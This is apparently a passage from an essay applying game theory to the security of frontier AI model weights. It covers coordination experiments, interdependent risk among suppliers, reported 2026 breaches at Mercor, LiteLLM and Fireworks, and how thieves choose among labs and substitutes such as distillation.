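Experimenters have since found so many ways to get groups to coordinate that coordination failure may be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. In *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit told players to choose the number that would be best for everyone. This worked in groups whose members stayed together, as long as the players both received the message on paper and heard it read aloud. Reading it aloud made it common knowledge, because each player knew that all the others had heard it too. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups between rounds, the message wasn't enough, and only a bonus for success solved the problem.

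Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit also review other attempts to improve coordination. Brandts and Cooper had a manager lead four workers who were stuck at low effort. A bonus raised their effort, and a larger bonus worked no better than a small one. In a later study by the same pair, letting the manager talk to the workers helped more than changing the bonus. Talk among equals is less reliable. Blume and Ortmann let groups of nine announce their intended numbers before choosing, and in only one group in eight did every member choose 7 in all eight rounds.

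Varian's solution is to have the parties act in turn and in full view of each other, which requires no bonus or announcement. Suppose the first of the three cloud providers installs 3 units of security. The second sees this and knows that the third will match whatever the first two do, up to the 3 units it wants for itself. The second therefore also chooses 3 units, and so does the third. The first provider can work this out beforehand, so it takes no risk by starting high. It has to know how much security the others want, but it doesn't have to trust their promises.

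Hess and colleagues found some support for this in the laboratory, where coordination improved once players could choose when to move. But Varian's argument depends on the later parties being able to see the first party's effort. If the first provider announces a budget and the second can't check whether it spent the money, the two are in effect choosing at the same time. The effort must also last, because if the first provider could quietly cut back after the others had followed, they would have the same doubts as before.

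### From students to companies

The experiments show that doubt alone can cause failure. Every player in van Huyck and colleagues' game had the same payoffs and would have gained from a higher minimum, so unequal stakes can't explain why the large groups fell to 1. In a real supply chain, weak protection could come from doubt or from unequal stakes. One way to tell which is to ask whether a party would spend more on protection if it were certain that everyone else was well protected. A cloud provider held back by doubt would spend more, but a contractor with almost nothing to lose would not.

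Shafran's student subjects earned only about $9 each, and a company setting a security budget has more reason to think carefully. But if every payoff in van Huyck and colleagues' game were a million times larger, a player who cared only about average earnings would still need to be 95 per cent sure of each of fourteen partners. A cautious company might want to be surer, because a large loss could threaten its survival.

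A more important difference is that companies can talk, sign agreements, inspect one another and sue, which the players in the basic experiments could not do. This should make coordination failure less common among companies, at least where effort is easy to check, as with hardware keys.

Companies also change course much more slowly. A player who chose 7 when another chose 1 lost 60 cents and could switch to 1 in the next round. A cloud provider that rebuilds a data centre and then finds its partners haven't done the same can't get the money back. This makes high effort riskier but also more convincing once it is in place, because partners who have inspected a working isolated network can be fairly confident that it will still be there next year.

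The experiments are therefore better evidence of what helps than of how much it helps. Holders of weights should be more likely to make a high effort if there are fewer of them, if there is a visible record and if they act in sequence. The 18 per cent success rate of three-player groups is weak evidence of the odds for a particular lab and its two cloud providers, which have different stakes and have probably been negotiating for months.

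### Letting partners see the effort

A lab normally has a separate contract with each cloud provider. Its audits may show that both Amazon and Google guard its weights well, but Amazon doesn't necessarily learn what the lab found at Google. Each provider then has to take the lab's word about the others. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit's results suggest that it would be better to give everyone who holds the weights the same findings, and to make sure each knows that the rest have them.

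Competing cloud companies would object to showing one another the details of their defences, and a document with those details would be valuable to a thief, but they may not need to share that much. The newcomers in Weber's experiment saw only the lowest number from each round, without learning who had chosen it, and that was often sufficient to keep a group at a high level. An independent auditor could tell all the holders the lowest security level that any of them had reached, without naming the company. The holders would have more reason to believe the auditor than one another.

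Disclosure can also make matters worse. Van Huyck and colleagues told players the lowest number after every round, but this didn't help any large group coordinate on a higher one. Once players had seen a 1, choosing 1 was sensible. If an auditor told every holder that one of them was far behind, the rest might reasonably spend less on securing that model. The auditor would do better to tell the weak holder privately and give it time to improve before reporting to the group. If it can't or won't improve, the lab can remove its copy before the others lower their security to match.

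For each new model, a lab can start again with a small group. It could begin with one provider, let each side inspect the other's controls, and add other providers one at a time after showing them the group's record. Weber's experiment is less useful for an older model that many companies already hold, because he found no way to raise effort in a large group that had settled on low effort. A recognised security standard could help there by giving the parties one level of security to expect from each other.

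The lab is well placed to go first. If Anthropic lets its cloud providers inspect an isolated network in operation, they can see that weak protection at Anthropic won't waste their own extra spending on security. A published plan to build such a network is weaker evidence. The same openness could backfire in maintaining open-source software. If a lab visibly pays for thorough reviews of PyTorch, other users have a reason not to pay for any.

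A contractor with little to lose from a theft won't spend more on security just because it sees others doing so. Removing its access to the weights avoids this problem and leaves the remaining parties with one fewer partner to doubt.

Rival labs can have similar doubts about one another even though they hold different weights. If two labs have models of almost equal ability, a leak from one reduces what the other gains by protecting its own weights. A lab willing to slow its research to improve security may therefore wait for evidence that its rivals are doing the same. Outside reviewers with access to several labs could provide that evidence if they checked the controls in operation and applied the same test to each lab.

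## How one supplier's breach endangers its partners

A lab that spends heavily on security can still lose secrets through a supplier. *Contagion* is a breach at one party that exposes another. If hackers copy a lab's training data from a contractor's servers, for example, the guards at the lab's own data centre cannot stop them. Contagion can also make a company less willing to protect itself, because protection is worth less if hackers may still reach the company through somebody else.

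### Luggage that changes planes

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates the problem with two airlines that each decide whether to screen luggage for bombs. Screening removes the danger from bags that an airline checks in itself, but not from bags transferred from the other airline, because airlines didn't rescreen them. El Al was the only exception until the early 2000s (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004).

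The Lockerbie bombing of December 1988 is a real case. By one account, terrorists checked a bag containing the bomb in Malta with an airline that had minimal security. The bag changed planes at Frankfurt and again at Heathrow, where it went onto Pan Am flight 103. Staff at both airports assumed somebody had inspected it in Malta.

In the model, *L* is the loss from a bombing and *c* is the cost of screening. An airline that doesn't screen has a chance *p* of losing a plane to a bag it checked in itself, and a chance *q* of passing a bomb to the other airline. A second bombing adds nothing to the loss because the first is already ruinous. Kunreuther and Heal set *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 95. The table gives each airline's expected cost, with airline 1's first.

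| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 screens | 95, 95 | 295, 100 |
| Airline 1 does not screen | 100, 295 | 280, 280 |

If its partner screens, an airline that also screens avoids an expected loss of *pL*, or 100, so screening is worth its cost of 95. If the partner doesn't screen, there is a 20 per cent chance that a transferred bomb will destroy the plane anyway, in which case the airline's own screening saves nothing. Screening is then worth only *pL*(1 − *q*), or 80, which is less than it costs. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both airlines to screen, and also for neither to screen.

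There are two equilibria when the cost of screening is between *pL*(1 − *q*) and *pL*, here 80 and 100. (The working paper reverses these bounds once but gives them correctly a few pages later.) Each airline screens regardless of what the other does if the cost is below 80, and neither screens if it is above 100.

When screening costs between 100 and 280, the airlines face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by not screening although both would be better off if both screened. At a cost of 150, each would pay 150 if both screened and 280 if neither did. But either could cut its own bill to 100 by dropping out while the other kept screening, so reassurance that the partner will screen wouldn't help. In this example, disregard for the partner's losses matters over a cost range of 180, compared with 20 for doubt about the partner.

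Kunreuther and Heal first describe *q* as the chance that an airline passes on a bomb it has already accepted, but in their calculations they use it as the overall chance that a bomb arrives from an unscreened partner. On the first reading, the overall chance would be 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. Screening would then be worth 98 even if the partner did not screen, so both airlines would buy it at 95. A partner's failure to screen reduces the value of screening only in proportion to the risk it adds, which here is 2 per cent.

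### From two airlines to a network

A bag with a bomb in it can destroy only one plane. In a network of computers, a hacker who gets into one machine can often reach all the rest. Kunreuther and Heal compare the two cases for any number of parties, *n*. If no other party protects itself, the expected loss that the others inflict on a protected party is

*L*[1 − (1 − *q*/(*n* − 1))ⁿ⁻¹] for the airlines, and *L*[1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹] for the computers.

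The table shows how much a party's own protection is then worth to it, with the same *p*, *q* and *L* as before.

| Number of parties | A breach can spread to one other party | A breach can spread to every other party |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 81 | 64 |
| 10 | 82 | 13 |
| 50 | 82 | Less than 0.01 |

Adding more airlines makes little difference, because each dangerous bag could end up on more planes and is therefore less likely to reach any particular one. In the computer network, however, every added machine is another way in. With fifty unprotected machines, an owner is almost certain to suffer damage through someone else's machine, so they have almost no reason to pay for protection if the others don't.

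How far a breach spreads depends on how the companies are connected. Malicious code in a widely used software package can reach every company that installs the package. A breach at a data contractor that works for three labs endangers all three, but a breach at one of those labs normally doesn't affect the other two.

### Tipping

Kunreuther and Heal find that when all the parties are alike, either all of them invest in equilibrium or none do. In a later paper, they allow the parties to differ and examine how a group could move from nobody investing to everybody investing. Their example has three airlines, each with 1,000 at stake.

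| | Airlines 1 and 2 (each) | Airline 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bomb on its own plane if it doesn't screen | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of passing a bomb to each of the others | 10% | 30% |
| Cost of screening | 85 | 200 |
| Value of screening if nobody else does | 63 | 162 |
| Expected cost if nobody screens | 433 | 352 |
| Expected cost if everybody screens | 85 | 200 |

Screening is worth 63 to airline 1. Removing its own 10 per cent risk is worth 100, which is multiplied by the 90 per cent chance that no bomb arrives from airline 2 and the 70 per cent chance that none arrives from airline 3. Since 63 is less than the price of 85, airline 1 doesn't screen, and neither do the other two at their own prices.

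Now suppose airline 3 starts screening, perhaps because a regulator requires it. The value of screening to airlines 1 and 2 rises to 90, so they both start screening too. Heal and Kunreuther call this *tipping*. A *critical coalition* is a group whose investment leads everyone else to invest, and a *minimum critical coalition* is the smallest such group. Here it is airline 3 alone.

The change can also spread in steps, which they call *cascading*. If airline 2's screening cost were 95 instead of 85, it wouldn't start screening just because airline 3 did. But airline 1 would still follow airline 3. Once all its partners were screening, airline 2 would gain the full 100 from screening, so it would start too.

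A minimum critical coalition consists of the parties that impose the most risk on others, who may not be those with the most to lose. If Airline 3 expected nobody to follow, it would expect to lose 38 by going first. The other two would gladly cover that loss between them, because each would save 348.

The smallest critical coalition is not always the cheapest to persuade, although Heal and Kunreuther also argue that it is, and the abstract of the published version, *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007), repeats the claim. Their proof shows that the cheapest coalition has no member to spare, but such a coalition can still be larger than another one. Suppose screening costs 75 each for airlines 1 and 2 and 195 for airline 3. Airline 3 alone can tip the others, and persuading it costs 33. Airlines 1 and 2 together can tip airline 3, and persuading them costs 12 each, or 24 in total. Anyone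 trying to start such a change in a supply chain should compare the cost of persuading several groups before approaching the single riskiest firm.

Tipping also requires that a second loss add little to the first. If losses added up, an airline's own screening would save it the same 100 whatever the others did. Theft of weights largely meets this condition, because a second leak of the same model does little further harm. Theft of training data often doesn't meet it. If a lab has given two contractors different material, a leak at one leaves the other's material just as worth guarding, so better security at the first gives the second no extra reason to improve.

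### A small contractor and a large lab

A lab and its contractor have much more unequal amounts at stake than the airlines do. In the running example, the lab has $1,000 million to lose and the contractor has $4 million. Suppose that hackers have a 10 per cent yearly chance of breaking into either one if it is unprotected, and that a break-in at one spreads to the other 20 per cent of the time. Each unprotected party then poses a 2 per cent yearly risk to the other. The next table gives the yearly value of protection in millions of dollars. The lower figures apply if the other party is unprotected.

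| Who protects itself | Value to that party | Value to the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 98 to 100 | Less than 0.1 |
| Contractor | 0.39 to 0.40 | 18 to 20 |

Protecting the contractor benefits the lab about fifty times as much as it benefits the contractor itself. The contractor gains almost nothing from the lab's protection, even on the generous assumption that a breach spreads as easily from lab to contractor as from contractor to lab.

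If protection costs the contractor $1 million, the lab can't persuade it to invest just by protecting itself, because that raises the value of protection to the contractor by only about $8,000. The lab has to pay the contractor, threaten to leave, or reduce the contractor's access. One careless contractor also gives the lab little reason to forgo its own protection, since it reduces the value of that protection only from $100 million to $98 million. The lab still remains exposed to a breach at the contractor.

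With fifty careless contractors like this one, the chance that hackers reach the lab through at least one of them rises to 64 per cent a year. The lab's own protection is then worth $36 million instead of $100 million. If it costs $46 million, as in the earlier example, the lab is better off without it. It would be worth buying again only if at least twelve of the contractors protected themselves. The lab could pay all fifty to do so for about $30 million, which is small compared with what it stands to lose.

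The lab could also make breaches less likely to spread. If tighter limits on access cut the chance of a breach spreading from 20 to 2 per cent, the fifty contractors together would pose a risk of under 10 per cent, and the lab's own protection would be worth $90 million, without any contractor having spent more. El Al did something similar when it checked the bags it received from other airlines. Heal and Kunreuther show that such complete protection reverses the usual incentive, so that a party that can shut out its partners' risks as well as its own has more reason to pay for protection when those partners are careless.

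A yearly risk of 64 per cent is far too high an estimate for weights, because most contractors can't access them. It is more plausible for the other secrets that labs share with suppliers, such as training data and details of how their systems are set up.

### How hackers reached Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. In March 2026 hackers breached Mercor through at least two software projects.

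LiteLLM is a free, open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Programmers typically download it millions of times a day. On 24 March, intruders published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, which blocked them after about 40 minutes. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers say they believe the intruders used credentials stolen in a wider attack on Trivy, a tool the developers used to scan their own software for security problems.

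Anyone who installed either version during that time ran code that searched their computer for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials, and sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's. Some victims had LiteLLM only because another package they used installed it automatically.

Mercor confirmed the incident on 1 April and said it was one of thousands of companies affected, as Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. It hired outside investigators but did not confirm what the hackers had taken. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and published samples. Nolan notes that it wasn't clear how Lapsus$ had got the data, since researchers attributed the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP. Researchers at the security firm Wiz thought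 the two groups had recently begun working together.

Besides personal records, the hackers may have obtained details of how leading models are trained, according to Wired reporting cited in The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. OpenAI continued its Mercor projects while it investigated, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. A class action over the breach covers more than 40,000 people.

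The attack fits the model's computer network example better than its airline example, because one poisoned package endangered every company that installed it. It also resembles the Lockerbie bombing in that companies that automatically accepted the newest version of LiteLLM were relying on someone earlier in the supply chain to have checked it.

A simple precaution would have blocked this route, however. LiteLLM says that customers who ran its official packaged version were unaffected, because that version fixes which release of each component it installs. Any company that had done the same before 24 March would not have received the malicious code from PyPI, though the practice also delays genuine security fixes until someone updates the list of fixed releases. Most other security spending at Mercor, such as on more guards or better staff vetting, would not have stopped this attack.

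The labs could take no equivalent precaution once their material was on Mercor's systems. They could only have sent less of it or checked Mercor's defences beforehand.

Mercor also differs from the hypothetical contractor with $4 million at stake. Investors valued it at $10 billion, and it depends on a few large customers. Losing Meta's work alone could be very expensive, so Mercor should care a good deal about security. The mismatch between cost and harm was greater further up the supply chain, where the developers of two widely used tools bear only a small part of the losses suffered by the thousands of companies that run them.

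After the theft, the LiteLLM developers stopped all new releases, replaced the maintainers' credentials and brought in Google's Mandiant security team. On 30 March they resumed releases with a new system that keeps its stages isolated from one another, and they began signing their packaged versions so that users can check where they came from. These changes protect every LiteLLM user.

Meta's suspension probably did little to limit the damage, because it could not recover data that had already leaked. It does give other contractors a reason to think they will lose a customer if they are breached. OpenAI's decision to continue, if Particle.news is right, weakens that reason.

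### How outsiders reached Mythos

When Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from general release in April 2026, it offered a version called Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies. Bloomberg, relying on documents and an unnamed person, reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. Jungco (2026) notes in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

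One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). The group reportedly combined this access with a guess about where the model was located online, based on knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had found no evidence of activity beyond that environment. It didn't publicly identify the vendor, so the connection with Mercor rests on Bloomberg's reporting.

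If the reporting is right, the two suppliers' weaknesses combined in a way that the airline model leaves out. A bomb in the airline model does its damage when it reaches another airline, but the information from Mercor was harmless to Anthropic's model until someone with a contractor's access used it. Suppose that such a person had a 1 per cent chance of guessing the location unaided and a 50 per cent chance with the leaked information. The breach at Mercor would then have made a dishonest worker at the other vendor fifty times as likely to find Anthropic's model, although nothing at that vendor had changed.

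Neither supplier could easily have taken this into account, because Mercor would have had to foresee that its records would help someone misuse another company's login, and the other vendor would have had to know what Mercor had lost. Only Anthropic dealt with both suppliers. After a breach at any supplier, a lab can ask what the thieves have learned about its other suppliers and change whatever they could now guess. The address was a weak barrier in any case, because outsiders could work it out from past habits.

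David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the invited companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports him, since if 2,000 people have access and each has a one in a thousand chance of sharing it, the chance that at least one does so is 86 per cent. Lindner also said that China must already have got in, but this is a guess, because a leak to some curious forum members is not evidence that a foreign government has access.

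The forum's members used Mythos without stealing its weights. The model stayed on servers that someone else controlled, and whoever ran them could cut off the group's access, which would be impossible if the group had its own copy. But the restricted release was meant to control who could use the model's hacking abilities, and for a time that control failed. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but people with worse intentions could have got in the same way.

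Labs often share suppliers, so one supplier's weakness can affect several labs at once. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at several labs in summer 2026 involved the same testing vendor. Anthropic promised more rigorous checks on its vendors in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

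### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, public theft of weights as of December 2025, while RAND had earlier counted one or two leaked models. These findings are compatible if a leak by someone who was allowed to have a copy doesn't count as theft, though the owner loses its secret in either case.

A breach at Fireworks AI in October 2026 qualifies the 2025 finding. Fireworks, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. At first it detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. Later that month it suffered a second breach. In an updated notice on 9 November, it said that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, as 林 (2026) reports in *警惕AI資安風險*.

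The second breach began at a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines. Criminals attacked the provider on 23 October and used it to get into the machines a day later, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Notion, which makes workplace software and used Fireworks as a supplier, then had to warn that the breaches had affected some of its own customers, who may never have heard of Fireworks or its cloud provider.

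A company has now publicly confirmed that intruders reached model weights, but the incident falls well short of the theft of a frontier model. The weights were incomplete, and a model with missing parts may not run unless the thief can get the rest. Nothing in the reports suggests that the weights belonged to a frontier lab. The intruders may not even have been looking for weights, since 林 links the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals resell stolen access to AI models. The finding of no confirmed theft still appears to hold for complete frontier models.

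The American agencies' accusations against six China-based companies, described in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), don't change this, because they concern distillation rather than stolen weights.

The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, because a theft becomes public only if the victim notices it and somebody discloses it. Suppose labs notice half of all thefts and one in five of those becomes public. Each theft then has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public. If five thefts had taken place, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none had become public. With twenty, the chance would be 12 per cent. The absence of public cases is therefore evidence against a large number of thefts, but hardly any evidence against a few.

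The attacker's motive also affects which thefts become known. Lapsus$ publicised what it stole from Mercor because an extortionist needs the victim to be afraid. The people who got into Mythos showed a journalist what they could do. An intelligence service with a stolen model would have good reason to keep quiet, so the record probably underrepresents the thefts that matter most.

Breaches that spread between companies are more likely to become public because more companies can disclose them. If each affected company has a 20 per cent chance of disclosing a breach, one that reaches ten companies has an 89 per cent chance of becoming public. After Fireworks notified its customers, Notion published its own notice. A lab whose weights were stolen from its own servers would have fewer partners to notify. The supplier breaches reported in 2026 are good evidence that breaches spread between companies,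 but they probably exaggerate the share of all breaches that begin with a supplier.

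## How attackers choose among labs, routes and moments

A thief who sets out to steal a frontier model can compare several labs first, unlike the criminals at Fireworks, who may have found model weights by chance. If any frontier model will do, the sensible choice is the lab that is easiest to steal from.

Grossklags and colleagues call this a *weakest-target* structure, in which the attacker hits only the least protected party and leaves the others alone. In a weakest-link structure, that party's failure harms everyone. For example, if five labs hold five different models, a theft from the most careless lab leaves the other four models secure, but if five companies hold copies of the same weights, a theft from the most careless one exposes the weights they all rely on keeping secret.

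Security spending can therefore make others safer or put them at greater risk. A cloud provider that guards its copy of Claude better makes Anthropic safer. But if OpenAI guards its own models better, a thief may turn to Anthropic instead. Böhme and Moore (2010) describe a similar pattern among internet providers, where criminals who build networks of hijacked computers concentrate on the least responsible providers and move on only when those clean up or shut down.

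### Outspending the other labs

In the first version of Grossklags and colleagues' model, an attacker who strikes always succeeds in robbing the least protected party. Suppose there are five labs, each with $1 billion to lose, and a 10 per cent chance that the attacker strikes this year. The least protected lab then expects to lose $100 million. If several labs tie for least protected, the attacker robs all of them.

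No set of fixed budgets is stable here. If all five labs spend $20 million, any of them can avoid being the target by spending slightly more. The others then have to follow, and budgets rise until they approach $100 million, when a lab does better to spend nothing and accept the risk. The rest can then cut back, since they need to spend only a little to stay ahead of that lab, and budgets start rising again.

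There is an equilibrium in which each lab picks its budget at random, so that the others can't simply outbid it. With *N* labs and an expected loss of *pL*, the chance that a lab spends more than *z* is

(1 − *z*/*pL*)^(1/(*N* − 1))

The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| Number of labs | Average spending per lab | Spending by all labs | Expected loss from theft | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
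| 2 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 67 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 5 | 80 | 400 | 100 | 500 |

Each lab's average cost is $100 million, the same as its expected loss if it spent nothing and the thief always chose it. Together, the five labs spend $400 million without preventing any thefts. Real labs don't set their budgets at random, but the calculation shows how much they could spend just to divert a thief to another lab.

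Grossklags and colleagues conclude that in weakest-target games the parties nearly always put in more effort than is best for the group. A planner in charge of all five labs would leave one unprotected and have the other four spend just enough to be better protected, at a total cost of little more than $100 million. Better still, the planner could set up a *honeypot*, a decoy system that attracts attackers and records what they do.

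### Why sacrificing one lab fails

The planner's solution depends on two assumptions that are wrong for frontier models. The first is that a theft harms only the lab that was robbed, but if a rival sells the stolen model cheaply, every lab loses customers. The second is that the public loses nothing, but attackers can use a stolen model to harm people, and that harm is much the same whichever lab the model came from.

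In a second version of the model, full protection keeps the attacker out and costs, say, $60 million per lab. Each of the five labs will buy it, because a lab without it would expect to lose $100 million. A planner who counted only the labs' losses would think this wasteful, since protecting all five costs $300 million and sacrificing one costs $100 million. But if a theft also did $5,000 million of harm to the public, the expected cost of the sacrifice would rise to $600 million, and protecting all five would be cheaper. In that case, the labs' self-interested rivalry would produce the right result for the public.

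A decoy could still help, because it needn't contain a real frontier model. A lab might store a large file of worthless weights where an intruder would look first, with an alarm that goes off when someone opens or copies it. The thief would discover the trick when they tried to run the model, but by then the lab would know that someone had got in, and perhaps how.

It matters a great deal to the labs which of them is robbed, but very little to the public. For the public, a group of labs with similar models is therefore only as secure as its weakest member. Suppose four labs have 4 units of security each and the fifth has 1, on the scale of the running example. A thief who targets the fifth succeeds 37 per cent of the time. This is an argument for common minimum standards, because raising the other four to 5 units leaves that figure unchanged, while raising the fifth to 2 units cuts it to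 14 per cent.

A lab can face a weakest-link problem among its suppliers and a weakest-target problem among its rivals at the same time, and it may not notice the difference. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, a follow-up to the work on these games, argues that people often underestimate how much the right security strategy depends on the threat they face.

### When one lab is ahead

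Labs are interchangeable to a thief only if their models are about equally useful. Suppose a thief ranks labs by the value of each model times the chance of stealing it. If the leader's model is worth twice as much as the others, the thief will target the leader unless the chance of success there is less than half that at other labs. In the running example, halving the thief's chances takes 0.69 extra units of security, which would cost the leader $7 million. If its model is worth ten times as much, the leader needs 2.3 extra units, or $23 million.

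When one lab's models are far enough ahead, it becomes the only target, and improving its security no longer sends thieves elsewhere. In April 2026, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos because of its hacking abilities, a thief who wanted those abilities had little reason to rob a lab whose models lacked them. Such leads can be short. By December, both OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards, so a thief who wanted that software had at least two possible targets. Security reviews had also reportedly put both companies at or just below SL3. If their defences are similar, small differences in their models could decide which one a thief prefers.

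The leading lab therefore has more reason to protect its weights than its rivals have to protect theirs. The lab just behind it may be tempted to rely on being the thief's second choice, but it could become a target if the leader improved its security or if the thief wanted more than one model.

### Getting the abilities without the weights

A thief might also skip the weights and distill a model from its outputs. In a September 2026 warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, and that Moonshot, for example, had used a significant amount of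 data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

According to the agencies, these companies tried to copy the best features of each American model, so a lab could not expect to avoid being targeted by being harder to copy than its rivals.

They were more flexible about how they reached the models. Some requests went directly to the labs, others through cloud providers or through resellers whose systems hide who the user is. When a lab blocked one path, software switched to another. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges from 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which might not look suspicious to someone checking accounts one at a time. The agencies recommend that labs, cloud providers and resellers compare what they see, and that labs subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training.

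In their warning, the agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This inconsistency makes the account of DeepSeek's campaign less reliable, though the labs' own complaints support the general picture.

Attackers can also steal research insights instead of weights. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), a former Google engineer indicted by the Justice Department in 2024 allegedly stole AI trade secrets and shared them with two Chinese companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to obtain such insights. Six are new compared with RAND's earlier work on weights, including drawing an employee into conversation, recruiting a former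 employee and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Experts consulted for the paper thought several of the 44, such as using exposed passwords, were feasible even for amateurs.

Stealing a good insight into how to build models can be more valuable than stealing a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole a year's worth of insights could do with one chip what would otherwise take almost three. Insights can also improve several generations of models, while stolen weights give the thief only one generation.

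The last substitute is the *open-weight* models that some developers publish, which anyone can download and run for free. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could make these models more capable with cheap techniques for improving a finished model. A criminal group that couldn't train a model from scratch might therefore still benefit from a stolen insight into such techniques.

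| Route | What the taker gets | What else the taker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | The whole model, including abilities the lab restricts | Chips to run it |
| Distillation | An imitation of what the lab sells | Access to the lab's model, and a training run |
| Stealing insights | Methods that can improve many models | Chips, data and skilled engineers |
| Downloading an open-weight model | A complete model, usually less capable | Chips to run it |

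### Is it still worth guarding the weights?

Guarding the weights prevents less harm if a determined adversary can get most of a model's abilities some other way. Let *s* be the share of the losses from a theft that would happen anyway, because a thief who couldn't get the weights would use a substitute. Guarding the weights then prevents only a fraction 1 − *s* of the losses it appeared to prevent, and the best level of security falls by ln(1/(1 − *s*)) units.

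In the running example, with $5 billion of external harm, the best level was 5.88 units for each of the three companies, at a total cost of $100 million. If *s* is 60 per cent, the best level falls to 4.97 units and the total cost to $84 million. Even a fairly good substitute therefore justifies only a modest cut in this kind of security.

The case for expensive protection against state hackers, however, weakens as *s* rises. At the $1,500 million per unit assumed earlier, it is worth spending $2,100 million if there is no substitute, only $730 million if *s* is 60 per cent, and nothing if *s* is above about 75 per cent. States are also among the attackers best able to use the substitutes, since some have the chips and engineers to act on a stolen insight.

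The usual reply is that the substitutes yield much less than the full model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April 2026 that foreign companies could not replicate the full capabilities of American models through distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios reported that he also doubted whether the copied abilities would hold up over time. The three agencies sounded more worried in September, when they wrote that distillation had significantly shortened the companies' development times and lowered their costs. Both views could be right, because an imitation can be worse than the original and still save its maker time and money.

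The reply is most convincing for the abilities that labs restrict. A thief who took Fable 5's weights would get everything Mythos 5 can do, but a distiller with an ordinary account sees only the answers that Fable 5's safeguards let through. The share *s* is therefore probably low for help with biological weapons, where the external harm could be greatest, and higher for everyday programming. The share for hacking is somewhere in between, since the agencies say several of the companies copied software engineering skills, which are also useful to hackers.

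An attacker can also use stolen weights immediately, whereas an insight is worth little to someone without the means to train a model. Attackers can study the weights to learn some of the methods used to make them, so protecting weights protects a few insights too.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. That makes sense against a gang that wants a working model, but the weaker protection could lead a government with its own AI companies to steal the insights instead.

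### Choosing among several copies

A thief who has settled on one model still has to choose among the companies that hold it. Varian's benefit-cost ratio also applies to thieves, who have something to gain and a cost per unit of effort. They may try harder because the model has become more valuable or because hacking has become cheaper.

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, compare two models of such a contest. The attacker needs to win only one of *n* targets, and the defender has to hold them all. Under the *lottery* rule, each side's chance of winning a target is its share of the total effort spent there. If the defender values success at *v*_D and the attacker at *v*_A, and *v*_D is at least (*n* − 1)*v*_A, the defender holds every target with probability

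(*v*_D/(*v*_D + *v*_A))ⁿ

A defender who values a model four times as much as the thief does keeps a single copy safe 80 per cent of the time, two copies 64 per cent of the time and five copies 33 per cent of the time. With a sixth copy, the defender's best strategy is to give up completely one time in five. Halving the thief's costs has the same effect as doubling the model's value to the thief. If AI tools made hacking half as expensive, the chance of keeping two copies safe would fall from 64 to 44 per cent.

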